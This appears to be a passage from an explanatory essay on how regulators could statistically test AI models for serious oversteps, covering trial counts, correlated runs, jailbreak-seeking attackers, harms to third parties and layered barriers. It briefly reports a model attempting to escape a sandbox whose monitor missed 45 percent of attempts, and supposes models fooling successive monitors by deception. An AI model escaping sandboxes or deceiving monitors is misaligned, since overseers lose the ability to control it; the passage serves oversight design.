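If no serious oversteps occurred, the rule of three would put their rate below one in 1,000 after stage 1, then one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and finally one in a million. Each stage is ten times as large as the last, so a model whose true rate was at the upper limit would produce about 30 oversteps in the next stage. The protocol therefore counts blocked attempts. If safeguards stopped 99 percent of the 30, the chance that at least one got through would be about one in four. If safeguards missed 45 percent, as the monitor in UK AISI's weakest sandbox did when Mythos 5.2 tried to escape, 13 or 14 would get through.

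The protocol would be very hard to pass. A model would need a true rate of about one overstep in five million to have an even chance of completing all four stages without any. One that overstepped once in 10,000 sessions would have a 5 percent chance of passing stage 2. The regulator could allow one overstep in a longer test, since one overstep in about 4,700 tasks supports the same upper limit on the rate as none in 3,000. It could also define "serious" more narrowly. Companies would fight hard over that definition because it would determine which models passed.

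### Three million clean trials

The figure for stage 4 comes from the same formula as the bound for the eight pumps. A model that fails exactly once in a million trials should have only a 5 percent chance of completing all *n* independent trials without a failure:

(1 − 0.000001)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999999) ≈ 2,996,000

That is about three million trials. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million, and two to about 6.3 million.

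If each trial took ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the model could finish all 3 million in 50 hours. But if a person spent five minutes checking each result, the work would take about 140 years full-time. The developer would therefore have to use AI judges, which also make mistakes. If the judges missed a fifth of all failures, the developer would need about 3.75 million trials.

One in a million is also a high failure rate for a popular product. If people used the model a billion times a day, it could fail 1,000 times a day.

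### Shared flaws

The calculation assumes that each trial provides fresh evidence, but copies of a model share the same weights, and developers often run them on variations of the same tasks.

Suppose the three million trials consist of 3,000 scenarios with 1,000 runs of each. Statisticians measure how similar the runs of one scenario are with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The trials are then worth roughly

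3,000,000 / (1 + 999*ρ*)

independent ones.

| Correlation between runs of one scenario | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | About 273,000 | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | About 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a slight similarity between runs weakens the result about elevenfold. The developer would learn far more from writing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

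A flaw shared by every copy of a model can also affect all its users at once. If a heart valve breaks in one patient in 1,000, doctors see scattered cases and can warn everyone else, but Grok's faulty instructions were active across the whole service at the same time. Releasing a model to 1 percent of users for the first two weeks helps, but only if the flaw appears in that time.

### Attackers who look for the failure

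Failure rates describe ordinary use, in which people run into faults by chance, but an attacker searches for them. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, an attacker whose program tries 1,000 random prompts a minute has a 95 percent chance of finding one within 50 hours. That is three million attempts, the same number the developer needs to show that such failures are rare.

A real attacker would do better than random guessing at finding a prompt that works, and could then post it online, where it would work nearly every time for anyone who copied it. After that, the average failure rate measured in testing would be a poor guide to the danger. Artificial hearts don't carry this risk, because a patient couldn't search for a movement that breaks the device and pass it on to other patients.

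A regulator therefore needs a different measure for misuse. It could require several teams of skilled attackers to try to misuse the model for a fixed number of hours, then measure how much help the model gave them and how quickly the developer fixed each vulnerability. The result would be out of date as soon as attackers invented a better method, so the tests would have to continue after release.

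### People who never enrolled

AI Now distinguishes between an AI system's users, such as an employer that buys a hiring program, and its subjects, such as the applicants it rejects. The applicants did not choose the program and may gain nothing from it. If a criminal uses a model to empty someone's bank account, the victim has even less connection to the trial. The case for giving a dangerous artificial heart to a dying patient does not apply to the applicants or the victim.

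Counting failures per session also does not show how many people each failure harms. California law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer would need three billion sessions without such an incident to show by counting that the rate is below one in a billion sessions, and the public would be exposed to the risk before the trial had measured it.

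The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. This would give developers a reason to be careful and could compensate someone whose files a model had deleted. Liability would be little use after a catastrophe, because no company could pay for all the damage and compensation can't help people who were killed.

For the worst harms, a developer has to show either that the model lacks the necessary ability or that several barriers stand in the way. If three barriers each fail at most once in 100 attempts, all three should fail together at most once in a million, and testing each takes only about 300 trials rather than three million. This calculation also assumes that the barriers fail independently, but a model clever enough to fool one monitor may fool the next, especially if both are copies of the same AI. At least one barrier should therefore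 be one the model cannot get past by persuasion or deception, such as a computer with no network connection.
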